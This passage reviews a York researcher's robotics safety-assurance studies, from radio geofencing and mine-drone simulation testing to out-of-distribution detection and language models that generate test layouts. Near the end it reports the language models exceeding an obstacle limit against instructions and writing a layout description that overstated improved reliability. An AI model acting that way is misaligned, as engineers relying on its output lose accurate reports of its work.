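Hodge worked with real machines in her next safety study, *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022). She, Hawkins, James Hilder and Ibrahim Habli considered factories that often change their layout. Automated vehicles there cannot follow fixed routes, and they may have to stay out of an area temporarily while someone repairs a machine. An obstacle sensor cannot detect a geofence, a boundary that exists only in software, and the team tested whether radio positioning could enforce one. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research and the AAIP funded the work.

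Each vehicle carries a tag that transmits very short radio pulses. Fixed receivers record when a pulse arrives, and software calculates the tag's position from the differences in arrival time. If the tag crosses a virtual line, a laptop sends the vehicle a command to stop. The supplier claimed that 98 per cent of positions were accurate to within 30 cm, so the researchers put the line 30 cm outside the danger zone.

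They drove two small robots at the zone from various angles in an 8 by 8 metre laboratory area. They varied the robot, its speed, the interval between the tag's transmissions and whether that interval included a random offset. In some runs another program competed for time on the robot's processor. They ran each of the nine combinations 50 times.

| Robot | Speed (m/s) | Tag interval | Competing program | Random offset | Entered danger zone |
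|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 100 ms | No | Yes | Never |
| 2 | 0.093 | 100 ms | No | Yes | Never |
| 2 | 0.277 | 100 ms | No | Yes | More than once |
| 2 | 0.093 | 100 ms | Yes | Yes | More than once |
| 2 | 0.277 | 100 ms | Yes | Yes | More than once |
| 2 | 0.093 | 200 ms | No | Yes | More than once |
| 2 | 0.277 | 200 ms | No | Yes | More than once |
| 2 | 0.093 | 200 ms | No | No | Once |
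| 2 | 0.277 | 200 ms | No | No | More than once |

In the two successful set-ups the robots stopped on average 36.7 and 34.8 cm short of the danger zone. An average is a poor guide to safety, because even in the set-up with a single failure the robots stopped about 25 cm short on average. Fifty runs without a failure are also limited evidence, because a system that failed one time in 20 would still have about an 8 per cent chance of achieving that. Hodge and colleagues estimate that a safety-critical use would need 16,369 runs of each set-up, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

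They concluded that the guarantee holds only under four conditions. The first two, which follow from the results, are that the vehicle travels no faster than 0.093 metres per second and that its computer gives priority to the stop command. At that speed a vehicle takes nearly two minutes to cover ten metres, which few factories would accept. The third is a gap of "at least" 100 milliseconds between transmissions. This looks like a slip for "at most", since the robots did worse with a gap of 200. The fourth is the random offset, for which the evidence is mixed. At low speed and a 200-millisecond interval, the robot entered the zone several times with the offset and only once without it.

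The interval between transmissions cannot fully explain the failures. Even the faster robot covers less than 6 cm in 200 milliseconds, so errors in position, or delays in the network and the computers, must have used up much of the 30 cm margin. The researchers also sent a robot through a cardboard tunnel to block the tag's line of sight, and it stopped as well as before. But cardboard is an easy test, and other researchers had found that obstructions made positioning less accurate.

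For the safety case, Hodge and colleagues propose "safety contracts", under which a component will provide a certain property, with a stated level of confidence, if certain conditions hold. For example, a pressure sensor might be accurate to 0.1 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence, as long as the temperature is above −20°C. Contracts suit a factory because the supplier of a tag knows the tag but not the factory, while the firm that assembles the system knows how the parts will work together. The factory could also switch tags without retesting the whole system, provided the new tag met the same contract. The contracts have to cover more than the tags, because in the experiment one extra program on a robot's computer was enough to break the guarantee.

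### Drones in a mine

Hodge next worked on ASUMI, an AAIP project on using drones to inspect mines. Newly dug tunnels can be unsafe for people, and a drone could survey them first. But the drone might hit someone, or break down and need rescuing, as the University of York's *Assuring the Safety of UAVs for Mine Inspection (ASUMI)* points out. A rescue could send people into a tunnel that might be unsafe.

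A safety case for such a drone has to specify its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to operate and its developers argue it is safe. For a mine drone, the ODD might cover the width of the tunnels, the lighting, the dust, the lack of satellite positioning and whether people may be present. Under SACE, which uses the term "operational domain model", developers argue that the system is safe inside these conditions and remains safe if it leaves them. *ASUMI*, by Hodge, Lewinska and colleagues, gives loss of signal as an example of a failure a drone might suffer underground. Developers can foresee this failure, so they can include it in the ODD and plan the drone's response. Other events will be harder to foresee, and Hodge said in her 2024 profile for the University of York that nobody can know in advance everything a robot will encounter, yet it has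 to respond safely every time.

In 2023 Hodge led the team that organised a hackathon on the problem, held jointly with the Oxford Robotics Institute. According to the institute's *UAV Hackathon*, 34 participants worked in five teams from May to November, and every team had members from both institutions. The organisers built a mock mine in a York laboratory, and participants also ran experiments at the Boulby Underground Laboratory. Hodge counts four publications as direct results, and says that research students were still using the software a year later.

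One result was Aloft, a simulator for testing how drones adapt to problems during a flight. In *Aloft* (2024), Imrie, Paterson and colleagues, including Hodge, describe how they built its virtual tunnels from a three-dimensional scan of a mock mine. Other researchers can connect their own control software to the simulator and test it. In the example supplied, the drone loses communications during an inspection and has to detect the loss and fly home by itself, quickly enough to save its battery but without hitting anyone. The 2020 drone paper had mentioned a return-to-home function only as a fallback if the navigator led the drone into a dead end, but in the mine project it became the function that the researchers had to make safe.

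*Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Conmy, Badyal and colleagues, 2024), which Hodge co-wrote for the robotics conference TAROS, describes the team's experience of developing the function. A drone underground has to build a map and find its own position on it at the same time, but a mine has poor light and few distinctive landmarks, and the harsh conditions make the equipment less reliable. The paper reports difficulties in using simulations for validation, which asks whether the developers have specified the right behaviour, and for verification, which asks whether the drone meets the specification. Aloft simulates a mock-up of a mine, so before relying on a successful simulated flight, developers would need evidence that the simulator represents the mock-up well enough and that the mock-up represents a real mine well enough.

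Simulation allows far more tests than anyone could carry out underground, but developers have to decide which ones to run. In *Situation Coverage Based Safety Analysis of an Autonomous Aerial Drone*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2024) considered how to choose a finite set of representative situations from the endless number a drone might meet. They later developed the idea into *SCALOFT* (2025), a test method for Aloft.

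### Emergency medicine and a senior research post

Hodge also contributed to research on a robot-assisted system to help hospital emergency departments triage patients, or sort them by urgency. Ashaolu, Hodge and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 emergency clinicians, of whom 61 per cent saw a role for computer-assisted diagnosis and would consider its output in their decisions. They were more worried about systems that diagnose autonomously, particularly about accuracy, responsibility for decisions and their own professional autonomy.

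After working as a senior software engineer, Hodge became a Senior Researcher in York's Department of Computer Science. Both posts were in safety, which had become her main field. According to her University of York page, which gives no dates for either post, as a researcher she worked mainly on the safety of AI in autonomous systems, especially robots. Her projects included one on detecting and treating tree pests and diseases.

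## Research fellow at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, 2024 to 2026

Hodge has been a research fellow at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy since at least October 2024, when the University of York published its profile of her. She was still at York, with funding from the centre, when *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) appeared in October 2026. According to her University of York page, she focuses on safe robotics platforms and the assurance of AI and robots in uncertain environments.

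One of her current projects is a set of robots to inspect and maintain a solar farm at York's Institute for Safe Autonomy, where the centre has its offices. In *Autonomous Robots in the Field*, Hodge and Ryan (2025) explain that electrical parts on such a site can overheat, plants around the panels can dry out and become a fire risk, and frames can corrode until they fail. Dirt, sand or moss can cut a panel's performance by up to 85 per cent. People have usually inspected solar farms on foot, which becomes impractical as the farms multiply and grow.

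Hodge and Ryan considered several kinds of robot. Small drones are quick and cheap, but they miss detail at ground level and cannot collect data in windy weather. Legged robots can step over small rocks, but they are slow, hard to maintain and use more energy than wheeled ones. That leaves wheeled robots, which can get stuck or overturn on rough ground. The robots could also move erratically, cause electrical arcing, or hit the panels or a worker.

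The safety case must show that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing them further would cost far more than it was worth. According to the University of York, the team wants evidence for each component and for the whole system, and plans to gather it in simulation, then in the laboratory and then in the field. Hodge and Ryan set out aims and hazards but report no trial results. The University of York's *Safe Outdoor Robotics in Complex Environments* describes a related project on the same farm, led by Olufemi Olayiwola, to develop robots that switch to a restricted mode when their sensors or communications become unreliable.

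### Thirty-two situations in a mine

Hodge also continued her work on mine drones. A full description of a mine includes dust, methane, airflow, machinery, crew and the materials of the roof and floor, which combine into thousands of possible tests. For SCALOFT, their 2025 test method for the Aloft simulator, Proma and colleagues chose five features with two values each: whether the drone has to turn a corner, whether there is an obstacle in its path, whether any of its waypoints is near a wall, whether the mine is lit or totally dark, and whether a person is present. This gives 2⁵ = 32 situations.

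The program picks a situation at random, marks it on a grid and flies the simulated drone through it. During the flight, it checks that the drone never collides with anything and that it slows down when it detects a person within a set distance. The program logs every violation and, at the end, calculates the share of situations it has tested.

Random picking wastes some runs on repeats. If all 32 situations are equally likely, 32 runs will cover about 20 of them on average, and covering all of them will take about 130 runs. The paper gives no final coverage figure, so readers cannot tell how much of the grid the drone flew.

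To test whether SCALOFT could detect faults, Proma and colleagues planted three in the drone's software. They derived the faults from the guidewords of HAZOP, a standard hazard analysis in which engineers ask what would happen if something came late, unintentionally or in too large a quantity.

| Guideword | Planted fault | What the drone did |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Detects people three seconds late | Failed to slow down |
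| Unintended | Registers a false collision every 20 seconds | Hit a wall |
| More | Larger distance at which a waypoint counts as reached | Went off course and crashed |

SCALOFT caught all three planted faults, but three are too few to estimate a detection rate. A more useful result came from the drone without a planted fault, which followed its route for a short distance in total darkness using its depth camera, then turned a corner and hit a bar. The developers could fit a light or exclude darkness from the operational design domain (ODD).

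Proma and colleagues admit that their choice of features does not settle how much testing is enough, and that they have yet to show that the method can handle a larger set of situations. They also assume that the drone's components have already been tested adequately. A further weakness is that each feature has only two values. If a drone flies safely in full light but crashes in darkness, the grid cannot show the light level at which it starts to fail.

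### Larger spaces and riskier situations

A finer grid soon becomes unmanageable, since ten features with five values each would give nearly ten million situations. Two lines of follow-up work were meant to get more from a limited number of tests.

Hodge co-authored *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025), which is about a robot vehicle in a warehouse. The paper uses a smaller grid than SCALOFT's, with 16 situations, but adds the probability of moving from one situation to another. When nothing is nearby, the vehicle has an 85 per cent chance of staying in that situation at the next step, a 5 per cent chance of meeting another robot, 3 per cent of meeting a person, 6 per cent of going through a door and 1 per cent of failing. Software then calculates the chance of a failure in fewer than ten steps.

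For a vehicle that starts with nothing nearby, the risk is 20 per cent. If it stayed in that situation throughout, the risk would be about 9 per cent, so more than half the danger comes from situations it may enter later. Testing each situation on its own would miss this. The risk is highest, at 44 per cent, for a vehicle that starts near another robot. Oddly, it is lowest, at 11 per cent, for one that starts with an obstacle, a person and another robot all nearby.

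No warehouse would accept a vehicle that failed this often, so the numbers are best taken as an illustration of the method. Proma and colleagues also assume that four of the 16 situations never came up in testing, and leave them out of the model. All four involve going through a door with an obstacle in the way, which seems worth testing. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis can miss rare but dangerous situations this way.

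The second line of work ranks situations by risk. *Fuzzifying the operational design domain*, a 2026 conference paper Hodge wrote with five co-authors, does this with fuzzy logic, in which a tunnel can be partly narrow and the light partly low. Proma (2026), the sole author of *Targeting the Right Situations*, tested the idea by planting five faults in the drone's software and running ten tests on each. Tests in situations with a risk score above 0.7 exposed the faults in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 12 for randomly chosen situations.

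That is a large difference, but Proma gives no result for the unaltered software in the same risky situations. The SCALOFT drone had crashed in the dark without a planted fault, so some of the 48 detections may be crashes that would have happened without the planted faults.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

No set of tests can include everything a robot will meet, so the robot also needs to recognise inputs unlike those it was trained on. This is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and it is closely related to the novelty detection in Hodge's 2004 outlier survey. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews the methods from the point of view of an engineer who has to build a safety case.

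They begin with a diagram of nested regions. The outermost, W, is everything that could happen in the world. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the machine learning model covers. M has gaps, labelled B, where the model did not learn properly. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe.

| Where the sign falls | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Outside C | A Chinese sign | The car was not meant for China |
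| Inside C but outside M | A rare European sign | Too few training images |
| In a gap B | A sign the model failed to learn | The choice of training settings |

The car may misread the sign in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The maker can restrict where people use the car, collect more images of the rare sign, or retrain the model.

The world can also change after training. In a covariate shift, the distribution of sensor inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not, as when a vision system trained on daytime images has to work at night. In a semantic shift, the labels themselves change because a new kind of sign comes into use or an old one acquires a new meaning. A dirty lens and a new sign might both set off an alarm, but they need different remedies.

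Hodge and colleagues divide detectors into filters and wrappers. A filter is part of the model. One of the simplest, from Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, flags an input if the classifier's confidence in its top answer is low. This needs no second model, but neural networks are often highly confident about inputs unlike any in their training data, and the filter then fails along with the model. A wrapper is a separate program around the model. It might be an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar input. Wrappers offer a more independent check but need extra computing. The boundary is blurred, and Hodge and colleagues treat the top-confidence score as a filter in one part of the review and a wrapper in another.

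Developers can use these methods throughout a system's life. In the specification, they should set a measurable target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, because nobody can test a requirement for "a robust OOD detector". When preparing data, they can look for gaps and wrong labels, or generate artificial examples near the edge of the ODD. During training and verification, they can use a detector to find where the model is weak, then may collect more data or narrow the ODD. Once the robot is in use, an alarm can call an operator or trigger a safe fallback. If a shift in the data lasts, developers may need to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

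### Missed inputs and false alarms

A detector can miss an unfamiliar input or raise a false alarm over a familiar one. Suppose a robot receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and its developers have two detectors to choose from.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 99 | 495 |
| Inputs judged correctly | 98.9% | 95.0% |

Detector A is more accurate. Detector B misses eight fewer OOD inputs but raises 396 more false alarms, so B is the better choice if a miss does more than about 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is likely if a miss could mean hitting someone and a false alarm means stopping for a few seconds.

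But more than four in five of B's alarms are false. If its operators grew tired of them and ignored one alarm in ten, they would let through about ten more OOD inputs, and B would lose its advantage. Hodge and colleagues say that avoiding missed inputs matters most in safety-critical systems, but they also warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it.

### What Hodge and her co-authors argue

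Hodge, Paterson and Habli insist that accuracy is not the same as safety, and the arithmetic supports them. A detector that judges ten camera images a second and is right 99 per cent of the time still makes six mistakes a minute. Whether these mistakes matter depends on what the robot is doing, which an accuracy score does not measure. They add that some researchers confuse accuracy with safety, but do not identify or count these researchers, so the review does not show how common the confusion is.

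They also argue that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe. They borrow an example from Rowan McAllister and colleagues, in which a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings enters one with a black ceiling. The colour makes no difference to avoiding collisions, but a neural network may become highly uncertain. The example is convincing, but the gaps labelled B show that familiar inputs are not necessarily safe either, since a model can fail well inside its ODD. The review's remedy is a detector that ignores whatever is irrelevant to the task. Such a detector is hard to build because its designers have to know beforehand what will be relevant in situations they have not foreseen.

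Hodge, Paterson and Habli conclude that monitoring has to continue for as long as a robot is in use, because nobody can foresee everything it will encounter. The need is clear, since weather, roads and people's behaviour all change, but the evidence that current monitors can meet it is weaker. Hodge and colleagues found that researchers had tested most of the algorithms on small or medium-sized data sets. Very few papers gave running times, and fewer still considered the worst case, which matters when a robot has to stop in time.

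They are cautiously hopeful about foundation models, large models trained on broad data. These can describe unusual scenes, generate rare examples and suggest safe fallbacks. In one study in the review, a model called CLIP detected unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones with over 90 per cent accuracy. However, the researchers had given it the names of the unfamiliar classes, which is impossible for hazards that nobody has anticipated.

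Hodge and colleagues see two main dangers. Artificial examples generated from an existing data set can reinforce its biases. A foundation model may also have been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar test images, so that the test no longer measures how it handles new ones. The review does not measure this leakage, but the possibility is a good reason to distrust high scores on public test sets, since foundation models train on vast amounts of data from many sources.

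### Language models as testers

In the October 2026 paper, Hodge and colleagues used language models to generate difficult tests. One model designs a layout of obstacles, a second criticises it and the first revises it. A simulated robot then attempts the layout 50 times. If it succeeds 45 times or fewer, has more than 24 collisions or reaches less than three-quarters of its targets, the program prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts for different ones. Everything runs on one laptop, so a company can keep its safety data private.

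The robot had learned to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular room, using the same learning algorithm as Hodge's 2020 drone navigator. The language models' 512 layouts caused more failures and collisions than either of two sets of 512 random layouts. The random layouts covered the space more evenly, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both kinds.

The comparison favours the language models, because their layouts usually had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most allowed. The random layouts had from one to 20 tiles and often fewer obstacles. Some of the extra failures probably came from longer and more crowded tasks, so random layouts of the same size would have been a fairer comparison. The language models also sometimes placed more than ten obstacles, against their instructions.

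Hodge and colleagues want to trace the causes of failure by grouping the descriptions that the models write for their layouts. This worked for one weakness, as two of the three worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. But the descriptions are not always reliable. A revised version of one of these layouts had, according to its description, a clearer path that improved reliability. Collisions did fall from 144 to 89, but successful runs also fell, from 43 out of 50 to 28. An engineer would need to check each description against the simulator's results.

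### Agile development, classification and standards

Hodge told the University of York in 2024 that she was keen to bring industry methods such as agile development into her research. Agile teams build software in short cycles and revise their plans as they go. In 2025 she and Osborne published AgileAMLAS in the journal *Array*. AgileAMLAS combines agile development with AMLAS, York's six-stage guidance for machine learning components. The two can be awkward to combine because a safety case depends on evidence about a particular model, and each new version can make some of that evidence out of date. A team that changes its model every few weeks has to update the safety case just as often.

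She also co-wrote *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a 16-author paper that presents a scheme for classifying AI systems. The scheme rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, including how far it can adapt, how varied its surroundings are and how much human oversight it has, and plots the results on a radar chart. It covers systems ranging from simple rule-based programs to agentic AI, which pursues complex goals with little supervision. One of the worked examples is a solar-farm inspection robot.

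Hodge's published views on regulation mostly concern technical standards. In the October 2026 paper, Hodge and colleagues argue that ISO 26262, the established standard for the safety of road vehicle electronics, has clear gaps where AI is involved. A newer document, PAS 8800, specifies what developers of AI for road vehicles must achieve but not how to verify it. They make a similar criticism of SACE, York's own guidance, which they say encourages testing in simulation but gives little detail on how to do it.

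INSYTE mentions frontier models, the most advanced AI models of the day, only to define agentic AI. Hodge's 2024 profile, the OOD review and the October 2026 paper all deal with harm that robots and other autonomous systems could do where they operate. None of the three takes a position on laws for frontier models or on whether AI could cause a global catastrophe.
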